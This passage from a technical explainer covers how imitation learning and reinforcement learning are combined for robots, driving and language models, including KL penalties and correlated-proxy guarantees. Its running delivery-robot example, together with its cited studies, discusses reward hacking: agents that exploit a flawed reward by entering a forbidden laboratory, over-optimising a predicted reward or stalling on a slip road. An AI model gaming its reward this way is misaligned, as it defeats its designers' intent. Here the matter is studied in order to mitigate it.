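| HIL-SERL: reinforcement learning from scratch, with an operator's corrections | not tested | 5.5 |
| EXPO-FT | 30 | 30 |

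HG-DAgger, which used corrections but no reward, improved little on cloning. HIL-SERL used both but had no pretrained model, and it did worst. It had been highly reliable in its original tests, where the objects started in a much narrower range of positions. With extra data, its successes rose from 0 to 27 on one task and from 1 to 13 on another. Thirty successes in a row on one task are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%, but the 240 successes across all eight tasks put the average failure rate at no more than about 1%.

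Some of the improvement may have come from the operator's corrections, but the method can work without them. In a follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026), nobody intervened during training, and average success on four fast-moving tasks, such as balancing a ball, rose from 42% to 97% with at most ten minutes of online data.

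Someone still had to write a success detector for each task. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, obtained the reward from the demonstrations instead. In the first stage of training, their model clones the demonstrations and also learns to predict $d$, the number of steps left until the goal. In the second stage, a frozen copy of the model supplies the reward:

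$$r_t = d(o_t, g) - d(o_{t+1}, g),$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$ and $g$ is the goal. A movement that cuts the predicted remainder from 30 steps to 28 earns 2 points, and dropping the object loses points. When the prediction is close to zero, the attempt counts as a success and ends.

With this reward, one person could supervise several robots as they practised pushing blocks around a table. Success rose from about 63% to 87% with about 3% more episodes. In simulation, spending 10% more robot time on practice raised success from 45% to 75%, while eight times as many demonstrations raised it to only 60%. The robots also practised pushing a banana, which none of the demonstrations contained. After about eight hours of practice on two robots, success rose from 63% to 85%, and the robots learned to push the banana at its middle or its tips so that it didn't spin.

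### Why language models need some right answers first

Group-based reinforcement learning makes the need for a starting point easy to calculate. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. Answer $i$, with reward $R_i$, gets the advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\mathrm{std}(R) + \varepsilon},$$

where $\bar R$ is the group's average reward, $\mathrm{std}(R)$ is its standard deviation and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two answers out of eight are right, they get about +1.73 each and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, so there is no gradient. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that even a wrong approach shared by the whole group then goes unpenalised.

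If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, all $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates this probability for groups of 16 at success rates of 10% and above. The two lower rows use the same formula.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that all 16 attempts fail |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 18.5% |
| 1% | 85% |
| 0.1% | 98% |

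Supervised fine-tuning that raises a model's success rate from 0.1% to 10% therefore increases the share of groups with at least one right answer from under 2% to over 80%. As *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) notes, a low success rate also makes the gradient very noisy in groups that do contain a right answer, because the gradient depends on the one or two attempts that happened to succeed.

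Language models can also start partway along a demonstration. Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, gives the model the opening of a correct solution and lets it write the rest. The training program adjusts the length of the opening so that about half the attempts succeed, because the gradient is most informative at that success rate, and later stops providing an opening. Like Salimans and Chen's agent, the model doesn't train on the part it was given. With the same amount of computation, accuracy on unseen hard mathematics problems was more than twice that of ordinary GRPO for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and 1.6 times for one with 1.7 billion.

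Fine-tuning is less useful if the model already gets some answers right. In their survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite a study of models that reason about images, where fine-tuning helped later reinforcement learning mainly when the original model was weak, and could do harm when the model was strong. They also report that some of the advantage claimed for more elaborate mixtures of the two methods came from errors in training software. After one team corrected the errors, plain fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning did best.

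### Forgetting the demonstrated behaviour

An agent can lose what it learned from demonstrations as soon as reinforcement learning begins. Algorithms that learn $Q$ values from recordings often keep them deliberately low so that the agent doesn't trust actions it has never tried. Suppose this leaves the delivery robot valuing the corridor at −20, when its true value is −4. The robot then tries the outdoor path, receives −7, and switches to it. It has to relearn the corridor's value before it performs as well as it did after cloning.

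*FORCE* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is designed to prevent this collapse. Before online training starts, the cloned policy runs for a while, and the $Q$ network trains on those runs together with the demonstrations, so that its values cover the states the robot actually reaches. In simulation, versions without this warm-up got worse as soon as online training began. Across four simulated tasks, the full method needed 32.5% fewer steps to reach 80% success. FORCE also trains the policy to imitate whichever of its own proposed actions have above-average $Q$ values. Without human intervention, it raised average success on six real tasks from 45.0% for the clone to 98.3%. In simulation, it averaged 82.3% success, compared with 71.1% for the best earlier method.

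The real robots also finished in 39 steps on average, down from 113. This was an improvement because the clones had been hesitant and jerky. But reinforcement learning can remove a useful habit in the same way. If staff always slowed down before a blind corner, a cloned delivery robot would too. With a reward of −1 per minute, slowing down only lowers the total reward, so further training tends to remove the habit. Keeping the demonstrations in the replay buffer doesn't prevent this, because the buffer records the slow trips along with their lower rewards. An algorithm can help protect the habit by also giving demonstrated actions a bonus, as DQfD does.

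### Cloning too closely

More cloning before reinforcement learning can hurt by leaving the policy with too little variety. Suppose one language model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while another always solves half the problems and always fails the rest. Both are 50% accurate. With groups of eight attempts per problem, the first model produces a mixture of right and wrong answers on more than 99% of problems, but the second never does, so GRPO can't improve it.

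This may be why, in work that Yu and colleagues review, early checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning made better starting points for reinforcement learning than later ones. The most accurate checkpoint may therefore not be the best one to use. One proposed alternative to measuring accuracy is to count the problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. With eight attempts per problem, the first model in the example would score over 99% and the second still 50%. Other methods change the fine-tuning so that the model keeps some probability on alternatives to the demonstrated tokens.

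Cloning may also train a network to extract features poorly suited to later learning. *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared ways to pretrain the part of a robot's network that processes images. Pretraining it by imitation gave little or no benefit over starting from random weights. Pretraining it to predict value raised the average success rate after reinforcement learning from 81.0% to 91.7%.

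### The reward can still be hacked

Suppose the delivery robot's cloned policy takes the corridor on 98% of trips, the laboratory on 1% and the outdoor path on 1%. The reward is still −1 per minute. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each round multiplies the probability of every route by $e^{R/2}$, where $R$ is the route's total reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The laboratory route's total reward is 2 points higher than the corridor's, so each round multiplies the ratio of its probability to the corridor's by $e \approx 2.7$.

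| Rounds of training | Corridor | Laboratory | Outdoor path | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1% | 1% | −4.01 |
| 3 | 83% | 17% | under 0.1% | −3.66 |
| 5 | 40% | 60% | under 0.1% | −2.80 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 99.6% | under 0.1% | −2.01 |

A designer who watched only the average reward would see steady improvement. Closer cloning would only have delayed the change. A robot that started with a 0.1% chance of using the laboratory would have needed just two or three more rounds. A robot that never tried the laboratory would stay in the corridor, but only because it had not found the higher reward. Narrow exploration, which holds back a language model, would protect the designer here by accident, and anything that made the robot explore more would remove that protection.

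The agent in Montezuma's Revenge likewise left its demonstrated route when it found the key, which was good because Salimans and Chen wanted a high game score. But Ghasemipour and colleagues found that their block-pushing robots could succeed less often if they kept practising past their best performance, and they suspect that the robots were over-optimising the predicted-steps reward. They also warn that such predictions are hard to get right for failures unlike anything in the demonstrations, which a robot may run into as it explores.

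In the EXPO-FT experiments, people judged the final trials instead of the automatic detectors, so the perfect scores don't come from fooling the detectors. But twenty minutes of practice gives a robot little time to find a flaw in its reward.

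## One training objective for imitation and reward

Ten rounds of reinforcement learning moved the cloned delivery robot from the corridor to the laboratory, because after cloning the demonstrations played no further part in its training. A designer can prevent this by keeping the imitation objective throughout and adding it to the reward objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

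The weight $\lambda$ sets how many points of return the robot should give up to match the demonstrations more closely.

### Choosing the weight

Let the robot choose only between the corridor and the laboratory, and let $p$ be the chance that it takes the laboratory. Its average return is $-4(1-p)-2p = -4+2p$. All ten demonstrations used the corridor, so their average log-probability is $\log(1-p)$, and the objective is

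$$-4 + 2p + \lambda \log(1-p).$$

As $p$ rises, the first part of the objective grows at a rate of 2 and the imitation term falls at a rate of $\lambda/(1-p)$. The two rates are equal at $p = 1-\lambda/2$. If $\lambda$ is 2 or more, the imitation term falls at least as fast as the first part grows for every $p$, so the best choice is $p=0$.

| $\lambda$ | Chance of the laboratory | Average return |
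|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −2 |
| 0.5 | 75% | −2.5 |
| 1 | 50% | −3 |
| 2 or more | 0% | −4 |

The reward and the recordings are the same in every row, so the robot's behaviour depends on $\lambda$, which neither of them determines. More recordings wouldn't help, because the formula averages over them, so a thousand corridor trips give the same result as ten. The right value of $\lambda$ also depends on the units of the reward. If the designer deducted one point per second instead of one per minute, $\lambda$ would have to be 120 to keep the robot out.

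The threshold of 2 is the number of minutes saved by going through the laboratory. This is also the smallest penalty that would keep the robot out on an ordinary day, so the designer still has to find much the same number. Unlike the penalty, which affects only the laboratory, $\lambda$ affects everything the staff did. Suppose they also spent a minute chatting in the mail room before each trip. Skipping that minute gains one point, so by the same calculation the robot always copies the delay if $\lambda$ is 1 or more. Any $\lambda$ large enough to keep the robot out of the laboratory therefore also makes it wait in the mail room.

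### Dense and scarce data

The two terms average over different situations. The return counts a situation as often as the robot meets it, and the imitation term counts it as often as it appears in the recordings. If a situation makes up a share $\mu$ of the robot's trips and a share $d$ of the recorded ones, the weight on imitation there is in effect

$$\lambda \, \frac{d}{\mu}.$$

Suppose a fifth of the robot's trips start at the goods entrance, but only one recording in 50 does, and the routes from there take as long as those from the mail room. With $\lambda = 2$, the effective weight is about 2.5 in the mail room and 0.2 at the goods entrance. The robot never goes through the laboratory from the mail room, but it does 90% of the time from the goods entrance. If no recording started at the goods entrance, it would always go through the laboratory from there. A neural network makes this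 difference smaller, because what it learns in one place carries over to similar places, but reward still has more influence, relative to imitation, in situations that are rare in the recordings.

This arrangement suits the delivery robot poorly, because its reward is wrong about the laboratory everywhere. It makes more sense when the reward covers what matters most in rare situations. That may be true of driving, because the rare situations are mostly dangerous and a crash is easy to define.

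### A car rewarded only for safety

Lu and colleagues, most of them at the driverless-car company Waymo, tested this division of labour with a method called BC-SAC. It adds the cloning objective to soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm in which one network estimates $Q$ values and another learns to choose actions with high values. The second network also gets a bonus for keeping its actions varied. In practice they alternated the two objectives, with one imitation update for every eight reward updates, and found the settings by trying many combinations.

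The reward has two parts. The first is zero while the car is at least a metre from the nearest vehicle and falls steadily as the gap closes, so a car 40 centimetres away scores −0.6. The second starts to fall from zero when the car comes within a metre of the road's edge, and reaches its minimum of −2 when the car is a metre off the road. The reward does not cover traffic lights, comfort or reaching a destination. A car parked well away from other vehicles and the road's edge would score zero, the highest possible total, so the incentive to drive has to come from the imitation term.

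The demonstrations came from over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 6.4 million training segments of ten seconds each. The researchers trained a classifier on about 86,000 human-labelled segments to predict whether one of Waymo's planning programs would crash or nearly crash in a given segment. They then used it to pick the hardest 1%, 10% and 50% of a separate collection of 4 million segments.

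They compared BC-SAC with plain behaviour cloning, with SAC trained on the reward alone, and with MGAIL, an imitation method that practises in the simulator and so learns to recover from its own small errors. A test counted as a failure if the car hit something or left the road at any point in the ten seconds. All the methods in this table trained on the hardest 10%:

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, ordinary mix | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
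|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| SAC (reward only) | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL, the better of the two imitation methods, and 40% less often than SAC. It also needed fewer demonstrations. When trained on only the hardest 1% of segments (about 40,000), cloning failed on 7.66% of the hardest test segments and BC-SAC on 3.61%.

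On the ordinary mix of driving, however, MGAIL failed slightly less often than BC-SAC, though the difference was about as large as the variation between training runs. This fits the idea that reward adds little where demonstrations are plentiful. BC-SAC also covered less distance than either imitation method, so some of its safety may come from driving more slowly. Adding a small reward for progress made the car cover considerably more distance without a major loss of safety, but a large reward made it less safe.

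Other variations used a tenth of the hard training data. A reward that falls gradually as the car nears a failure led to fewer failures than one that gives −1 only when a failure happens. Weighting collisions and leaving the road about equally worked best, as did an intermediate weight on imitation. Lu and colleagues list as a limitation that the imitation weight has to be chosen by rule of thumb.

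In a hand-sorted sample of 40 failures from each method, MGAIL had 16 small sideswipes and left the road eight times, while BC-SAC had eight small sideswipes and left the road twice. But seven of BC-SAC's failures came from moving into the wrong lane or merging badly, and none of MGAIL's did. BC-SAC's reward doesn't cover lanes, so the car had to learn about them from imitation, and the reward may have weakened what it learned. The sample is small, but one would expect this kind of side effect from adding an incomplete reward.

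In 15 of BC-SAC's 40 failures, another vehicle ran into it. The other road users in the simulator replayed their recorded movements and didn't react to the car, so if it braked where the human driver hadn't, the vehicle behind drove into it. Some of these crashes would probably not happen on a real road. This also makes the comparison with SAC hard to interpret, because a policy that drives unlike the recordings is more likely to be hit by traffic that doesn't react to it. Imitation may therefore have helped partly by keeping the car close to where the human driver had been.

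Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, removed both that flaw and the demonstrations. They trained a driving policy by reinforcement learning over 1.6 billion kilometres in simulation, where the other cars ran the same policy and so reacted to one another. Without any human recordings, the policy set new records on three driving benchmarks, and its driving looked realistic compared with people's. This weakens the claim that natural driving needs demonstrations, at least when developers can simulate enough driving. Any other behaviour the designers want must come from the reward or from what the cars learn by interacting with each other.

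### Reward in simulation, imitation in reality

Demonstrations are more necessary when the simulator looks different from the real world. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, trained robot arms with the weighted sum, taking the reward from a simulator and the imitation term from 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task. The robots first learned to imitate a mixture of real and simulated demonstrations. Reinforcement learning then improved them in simulation, while the imitation term kept training them on real camera images and movements.

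Across four real tasks, such as opening a drawer, the average success rate after the second stage was higher than after cloning for both robot models, rising from 40% to 64% for one and from 46% to 66% for the other. On a pick-and-place task, the full method succeeded in 81% of trials, compared with 6% for a version that never used the real demonstrations. Results seemed less sensitive to the weight on imitation than in the delivery example, since every value the researchers tried on two of the tasks improved on cloning. They evaluated only one trained robot model per condition, so the sizes of these gains are uncertain.

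### Expert answers among the model's own

Language model researchers have a more specific reason to combine the objectives. When all the answers in a group are wrong, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from them, even if a correct worked solution is available. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, which adds the worked solution to the group. Each group has seven answers from the model being trained and one from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

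The weight on imitation then follows from the scores. The expert's answer earns 1, and Yan and colleagues subtract the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation. If the model gets $k$ of its seven answers right, the expert's advantage is

$$1 - \frac{k+1}{8} = \frac{7-k}{8}.$$

When all seven of the model's answers are wrong, the expert's answer gets an advantage of +0.875 and each wrong answer gets −0.125, so the model learns mainly from the expert. When all seven are right, every advantage is zero and the imitation stops.

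At first this made the model's answers too uniform. The update pulls on each of the expert's tokens in proportion to $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the probability that the model already gives it. A token with a probability of 1% gets a pull of 0.01, and one with a probability of 50% gets 0.25. The model therefore mostly reinforced the parts of the solution that it might have written anyway, and neglected the unfamiliar steps. Yan and colleagues replaced $\pi$ in the objective with

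$$\frac{\pi}{\pi + 0.1},$$

which changes the two pulls to about 0.08 and 0.07. The constant 0.1 is again something the designer has to choose. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) reproduced the method, tried 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, and also settled on 0.1.

LUFFY scored 6.4 points higher on average than earlier reinforcement learning methods on six mathematics benchmarks, and 6.2 points higher on tests in other subjects. Yan and colleagues also reported that LUFFY could train a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, on hard problems where reinforcement learning alone failed.

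### Weights that change during training

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, propose a method to address problems that can arise when fine-tuning on demonstrations and reinforcement learning are separate stages. In their tests, fine-tuning a model after reinforcement learning lowered its average score from 49.4 to 37.4. The usual order, with fine-tuning first, gave 52.5, but they suspected that fine-tuning changed the model more than necessary and that reinforcement learning then had to undo some of the change.

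SRFT trains on everything at once: it fine-tunes on the demonstrations, includes them in the groups as LUFFY does, and learns from the model's own right and wrong answers. Two of the weights depend on the entropy $H$, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token:

$$w_{\text{demonstrations}} = 0.5\,e^{-H}, \qquad w_{\text{own right answers}} = 0.1\,e^{H}.$$

If the model is certain, $H$ is 0, the weight on imitation is 0.5, and the weight on reinforcing its own right answers is 0.1. If it spreads its probability about evenly over three tokens, $H$ is about 1.1 and the weights are 0.17 and 0.3. An uncertain model imitates less, which limits the disruption from demonstrations unlike its own writing. A model that is already nearly certain gets less reinforcement for its own right answers, so that it doesn't stop exploring altogether.

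SRFT averaged 59.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 54.5% for fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Fixing the first weight at 1 lowered the score to 55.1%, and fixing the second at 1 lowered it to 56.2%. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that the weights should adapt. But the adaptive weight on demonstrations cannot exceed 0.5, so fixing it at 1 also made it at least twice as large. A fairer test would have included smaller fixed weights.

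*SuperRL* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) uses a switch instead of numerical weights. The model attempts each problem several times. If any attempt earns a reward, the model learns from the rewards alone, and if every attempt fails, it imitates a worked solution. Training on the same problem can involve both methods, because a model that can sometimes solve it will still fail every attempt on some visits and imitate the solution then.

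Liu and colleagues trained models on five datasets and tested each on seven. SuperRL beat reinforcement learning alone in 24 of the 35 combinations and did worse in ten. The largest gain, from 23.6% to 53.5%, came from training on easy school problems and testing on much harder ones. SuperRL did badly after training on LIMO, a set of 817 very hard problems, and on HiTab, a set of questions about tables. On HiTab it scored 18%, compared with 30% for reinforcement learning and 39% for fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues suggest that a single success turned off imitation before the model had learned to work with tables.

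They also tried learning the two weights during training instead of choosing them. This did worse than the switch in nearly every combination, sometimes by a wide margin. After training on one dataset, the version with learned weights solved 10% of school problems, compared with 74% for the version with the switch.

### Rewarding similarity to an expert's steps

All these methods still depend on a reward for the final answer. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, turn the demonstrations themselves into a reward, for problems that a small model almost never solves. They divide each expert solution into steps. The model sees the problem and the expert's first few steps, reasons in its own words, and then writes the next step. Its reward is the similarity between that step and the expert's:

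$$R = \frac{2M}{T},$$

where $M$ is the amount of matching text and $T$ is the combined length of the two steps. An output in the wrong format gets −1. The score ignores the reasoning before the step, so the model can think in its own way as long as it ends up writing something like what the expert wrote. Since $R$ varies continuously, the attempts in a group usually get different scores even when none of them would lead to a right answer.

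Deng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 hard mathematics problems. Before training, the model averaged 24.6% on four benchmarks. Ordinary fine-tuning on solutions to the problems lowered this to 16.6%, apparently because the model overfitted to long solutions that it couldn't follow. Reinforcement learning on final answers left it at 24.5%. The step-by-step reward, based on the same solutions, raised it to 27.6%, or 28.3% when followed by reinforcement learning on final answers. Comparing whole solutions instead of single steps gave 25.9%, so dividing the solutions into steps produced much of the benefit.

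On a benchmark of real software faults, a model trained this way fixed 8.6%, compared with 4.2% for a fine-tuned model of the same size. But the two models learned from different demonstrations, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

Text similarity is a crude measure of a step's quality. If the expert writes "x = 3" and the comparison runs character by character, the wrong answer "x = -3" scores 0.91 while the correct "3 = x" scores 0.6. The method therefore favours the expert's wording over other valid steps. Training on final answers afterwards can correct some of this, because it gives full credit to any solution that reaches the right answer.

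### One stage or two

Errors in training software account for some of the published gains from mixing the objectives, as Yu and colleagues noted in their survey. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, identified two such errors in widely used programs. The more serious one affected fine-tuning when the software split each batch of examples into parts to save memory. Only the first part reached the optimiser, which updates the model, so if a batch was split into eight parts, the model learned from only an eighth of the examples. The other error weighted examples incorrectly when their lengths differed. Together, the errors lowered the fine-tuned model's average score from 54.0 to 48.3.

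The mixed methods ran on different software, so the first error weakened only the models they were compared with. It affected the comparison for LUFFY. SRFT's comparison had a separate weakness, a learning rate ten times lower than the one the other studies used. Limozin and colleagues repeated the two-stage training with the errors fixed:

| Method | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Other subjects, same model | Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B |
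|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 | 14.4 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |

The scores for SRFT, and for LUFFY on the first model, come from the original papers. Fine-tuning alone now beat LUFFY in mathematics. The two-stage method still scored 55.6 with 50 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 500, and used about half as much computation as LUFFY. SRFT kept its lead in other subjects.

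The Llama results suggest why two stages worked better. Llama had seen little mathematics, so it got almost no answers right at first. After fine-tuning, it solved about 60% of the training problems at the start of reinforcement learning. With LUFFY, it had to learn the mathematics from one expert answer in eight while the other seven were nearly all wrong, and it never got above 30% in 500 steps. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that LUFFY can rescue a weak model. LUFFY may do better than reinforcement learning alone, but ordinary fine-tuning does much better than LUFFY.

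None of this rules out a benefit from mixing the objectives after proper fine-tuning. Limozin and colleagues point out that the papers they examined hadn't tried this, since each presented its method as a replacement for the two stages. Limozin and colleagues didn't test SuperRL, although they name it among the methods whose comparisons need checking.

### Setting the weight through the data

In more recent experiments, models first train on demonstrations and then continue to train on them during reinforcement learning. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, use the same loss for demonstrations and the model's own attempts. Each demonstration gets a weight of 1. When the model attempts a problem several times, each right answer gets a weight of one divided by the share of attempts that were right, and wrong answers get zero. If four of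 16 attempts are right, each of the four gets a weight of 4, so the average weight across all 16 is also 1. The balance between imitation and reward then depends on how much of each kind of data goes into training.

In tests on logic puzzles with a very small model, the best mixtures were more accurate than training in separate stages, including on puzzles larger than any in the training data. Song and colleagues also tried the conventional weighted sum on the same data and found that its best coefficient varied between set-ups. With a well-chosen coefficient, the weighted sum often beat the shared loss on one group of harder puzzles but did worse on the other two groups.

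A proportion is easier to interpret than $\lambda$ and doesn't change if somebody rescales the reward, but somebody still has to choose it. In a second experiment, a larger model was trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning, while between 0 and 5% of its training text came from a general collection of web pages, code and worked reasoning. Larger proportions helped it keep its earlier knowledge and barely affected its accuracy in mathematics, but they made it less accurate at programming. Stopping the extra text halfway through improved its programming, but the model lost some of the knowledge it would otherwise have kept.

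## Staying close to demonstrated behaviour while optimising reward

An imitation term that averages over recordings has little influence in situations the recordings lack. The designer can instead first train a policy to imitate the demonstrations, then keep it fixed as a base policy. During reinforcement learning, in every state the robot reaches, it loses points for acting differently from the base policy, even if the staff never visited that state.

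### The KL penalty

The usual way to measure the difference is the KL divergence, which gives the objective

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = \sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(x)}.$$

Here $x$ is a whole route or, for a language model, a whole response. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and infinite if the new policy does something the base policy never does. The coefficient $\beta$ is the number of points of reward subtracted for each unit of divergence (researchers also use $\beta$ for the demonstrator's carefulness, which is unrelated). Developers of language models often use this penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses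 people will prefer.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, give the known solution:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rewrite the objective as $\beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the base policy with each option's probability multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescaled.

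Suppose the cloned delivery robot takes the corridor 99% of the time and the laboratory route 1% of the time. The laboratory route scores 2 points more, so training multiplies the odds of taking it by $e^{2/\beta}$. Now suppose a pallet blocks the corridor, and the clone chooses the laboratory route and the outdoor path equally often. The laboratory route scores 5 points more than the outdoor path.

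| $\beta$ | Chance of the laboratory, corridor open | Chance of the laboratory, corridor blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6% | 78% |
| 1 | 7% | 99.3% |
| 0.5 | 36% | over 99.9% |
| 0.25 | 97% | over 99.9% |

On ordinary days the designer can keep the robot mostly out of the laboratory by choosing a large enough $\beta$. When the corridor is blocked, no value of $\beta$ brings the robot's probability of entering the laboratory below 50%, because a stronger penalty only moves it back towards the clone's probability, which is 50%. For the robot's probability to stay at 7% with $\beta = 1$, the clone's would have to be about one in 2,000 on a day unlike any in its recordings.

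The formula also describes the earlier case where reinforcement learning followed cloning with no penalty. Ten rounds of that training correspond to $\beta = 0.2$, so stopping early works much like a KL penalty.

### A guarantee for correlated proxies

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan worked out when staying close to a base policy protects the true reward. Their starting point is that designers usually choose a proxy by picturing ordinary behaviour. In the motorway-merging simulator, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally, because faster traffic then gets everyone home sooner. A car that learns to stop indefinitely on a slip road, which human drivers hardly ever do, has left the range of behaviour in which higher average speed means shorter commutes.

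They call a proxy $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ across the states and actions that the base policy visits. The two rewards may differ by any amount where the base policy seldom or never goes. A reward model fits this definition if it is accurate on the base policy's behaviour. For example, if its mean squared error there is a tenth of the true reward's variance, $r$ is at least 0.9.

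Their main theorem says that

$$\frac{J_{\text{true}}(\pi) - J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The left side is the gain in true reward over the base policy, in units of $\sigma_{\text{true}}$, the standard deviation of the true reward under the base policy. The first term in the brackets is the gain in proxy reward, scaled in the same way. The second term is a deduction for leaving familiar territory. It uses the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures $\mu$,

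$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_{\pi}(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1,$$

which grows quickly when the new policy often does something that the base policy does rarely. The theorem doesn't cover policies that do things the base policy never does.

The proof splits the scaled proxy into a part linear in the true reward and a remainder with variance $1-r^2$ under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, redistributing the policy's visits can raise the remainder's average by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the linear part.

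We can check this on the delivery robot, using a base policy that takes the corridor on 90% of trips, the outdoor path on 9% and the laboratory on 1%. As before, the written rewards are −4, −7 and −2, and the true ones are the same except that the laboratory is worth −12. The correlation between the written and true rewards is then 0.55, because both are higher for the corridor than for the outdoor path and they differ only on the rare laboratory trips.

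| New policy | Change in written reward | $\chi^2$ | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the corridor | +0.25 | 0.11 | at least +0.01 | +0.35 |
| Corridor 98%, laboratory 2% | +0.29 | 0.11 | at least +0.11 | +0.19 |
| Always the laboratory | +2.25 | 99 | at least −12.1 | −7.65 |

The guarantee is highest when the robot maximises the written reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda = \sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$, or about 0.74 here. The best policy for this objective is roughly the one in the middle row. It uses the laboratory twice as often as the base policy, but earns more true reward on average because it no longer takes the slow outdoor path. The theorem's guarantee applies only to the average, so it is little help to a designer who wants the robot never to enter the laboratory.

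Laidlaw and colleagues show that a worse proxy gives a weaker guarantee, even though the factor $1/r$ grows as $r$ falls. The guaranteed gain is at most $(1-\sqrt{1-r^2})/r$ times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, and this multiplier is 0.63 at $r=0.9$ but only 0.05 at $r=0.1$. They also construct cases where a better policy exists but the guarantee can't rise above zero. In those cases, the robot would do best, by this measure, to stay with the base policy.

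*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) derives a tighter guarantee. Its method trains the agent against the worst true reward consistent with the proxy and the correlation, and the penalty replaces $\chi^2$ with $\chi^2$ minus the square of the scaled proxy gain. For the three policies in the table, the guarantees are +0.01, +0.19 and −7.65, and the last two equal the actual changes. In five test environments, policies trained with this method had better worst-case returns than policies trained with the original method.

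### State visits and action probabilities

The theorem compares how often two policies visit each state, whereas the usual penalty compares the probabilities of their actions. Small differences in action probabilities can compound into large differences in the states visited, as errors do in cloning. Suppose the base policy steers a robot 1 centimetre left or right at each step with equal probability, and a new policy steers left 60% of the time. The KL divergence between their actions is only 0.02 per step. But after 400 steps the new policy is on average 80 centimetres to the left, and the base policy ends up at least that far left on fewer than one trip in 20,000.

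Laidlaw and colleagues found the same problem in the insulin simulator, where a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each moment stayed close to it in action probabilities while the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. They also prove that for any penalty in a broad family based on action probabilities, there is an environment where some policy beats the base policy on the penalised objective but earns less true reward.

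Penalties on actions and on visits usually differ, but they are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one response to one prompt, because nothing happens after the response. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ as language models hold longer conversations and use tools.

Visit frequencies are harder to calculate than action probabilities, so ORPO (occupancy-regularized policy optimization) trains a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. When this network is well trained, its output estimates the logarithm of the ratio $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{base}}$, which ORPO uses to calculate how much to deduct from each step's reward.

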